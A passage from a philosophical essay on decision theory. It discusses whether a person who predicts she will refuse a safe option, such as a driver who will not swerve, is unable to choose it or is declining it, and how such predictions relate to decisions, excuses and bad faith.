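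This test gives no clear answer about acts that are unthinkable for someone. Schwarz leaves open whether wanting to touch a spider counts as a possible variation in the desires of a person with severe arachnophobia. If it doesn't, she can't touch the spider, and the same may be true of the mother who couldn't bring herself to give up her child. Hedden similarly allows that someone might be so averse to murder that she can't decide to commit one. So a person who finds the safe option unthinkable may be unable to choose it, as a driver without a steering wheel is unable to swerve, and in that case she isn't refusing it. An observer would need good evidence for this, since people often say "I couldn't" when they mean that they didn't want to.

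How the agent would describe her options also matters. In another of Schwarz's examples, someone finds a shrub of harmless blueberries but thinks they may be poisonous tutsan berries. Suppose she leaves them and eats a mushroom from her bag, which she believes is safe, and it poisons her. An onlooker who knew what both were could say that she refused the safe option and took the harmful one. But she believed she was refusing a risky option and taking a safe one, so the refusal shows nothing about her attitude to being poisoned. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, also defines options from the agent's perspective, and says they are typically decisions that she is certain she can make.

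### Planning around one's own refusal

If the driver declines the challenge because she knows she wouldn't swerve, she is treating her own future choice as something to predict. Hieronymi (2026) argues in a draft paper, *Prediction and Decision*, that this need not be dishonest, though some philosophers think it is because the choice will be hers. A person predicts what she will do by looking at evidence about what is likely, but decides what to do by looking at reasons for and against doing it. The two remain distinct even when the prediction is certain. Suppose neuroscientists have put a chip in someone's brain and tell her that they will make her decide to go for a walk at noon. She can believe them completely, but to walk intentionally, she still has to make the decision.

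People often predict their own choices without any conflict. Someone may decide to become a whistle-blower partly because she is sure she won't back down later. A conflict arises when a person predicts she will act differently from how she thinks she should. The best response is usually a device that changes the prediction, such as the rope that tied Ulysses to the mast. If the driver has no such device, she can decline, which is the next best plan.

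Hieronymi contrasts this with a fatalistic attitude, which is appropriate only towards things one's decisions can't affect. A person with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming fatal, whatever she does, can only plan around it. The driver's refusal is different, even if it is more certain than the illness, because whether she swerves depends on her decision.

People can also use a prediction as a pretext. Hieronymi discusses two cases from Stephen White about Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and has just learned an embarrassing one about a friend. In the first, Pierre reasons that he will give the secret away sooner or later, so he may as well tell it now and impress the popular crowd. In the second, he expects to blurt it out when it would do far more damage, so he tells it now, when it will do the least. White thinks only the first is unacceptable, because Pierre uses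 his own weakness to get a benefit he would have to give up if he were more loyal. Hieronymi puts it slightly differently, saying that someone making a next-best plan should still be guided by the reasons she would want to act on if she could rely on herself.

The same distinction applies to the driver if she has already accepted, can't get out of it, and expects to refuse to swerve. She is trying to limit the damage if she borrows a slower car with better airbags, but if she reasons that she is going to crash anyway and may as well enjoy driving at full speed, she is using her refusal as an excuse to do what she shouldn't. Unless the story rules it out, the murderer who kills one person today to save ten tomorrow could hand himself in to the police tonight. If he never considered this, it is hard to believe that his aim was to save lives, even though he seems to be limiting the damage like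 the second Pierre.

Hedden thinks that even if Procrastinate justifiably predicts that she would put off the work, and is right to decline, she can still be criticized for being unable to control what she does later. If she has no good evidence for that prediction, the fault lies in her belief about herself. He would excuse her completely only if her evidence of weakness were good but misleading, and didn't come from her own earlier irrationality.

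The driver who goes ahead with the race may face the other car in exactly the mood she predicted. She could tell herself that the matter is settled because she always knew she wouldn't swerve. Hieronymi, following Sartre, calls this bad faith, because the driver is pretending that a prediction can replace a decision. If she can still turn the wheel, she has yet to decide, and whether her prediction is right depends on what she does next.
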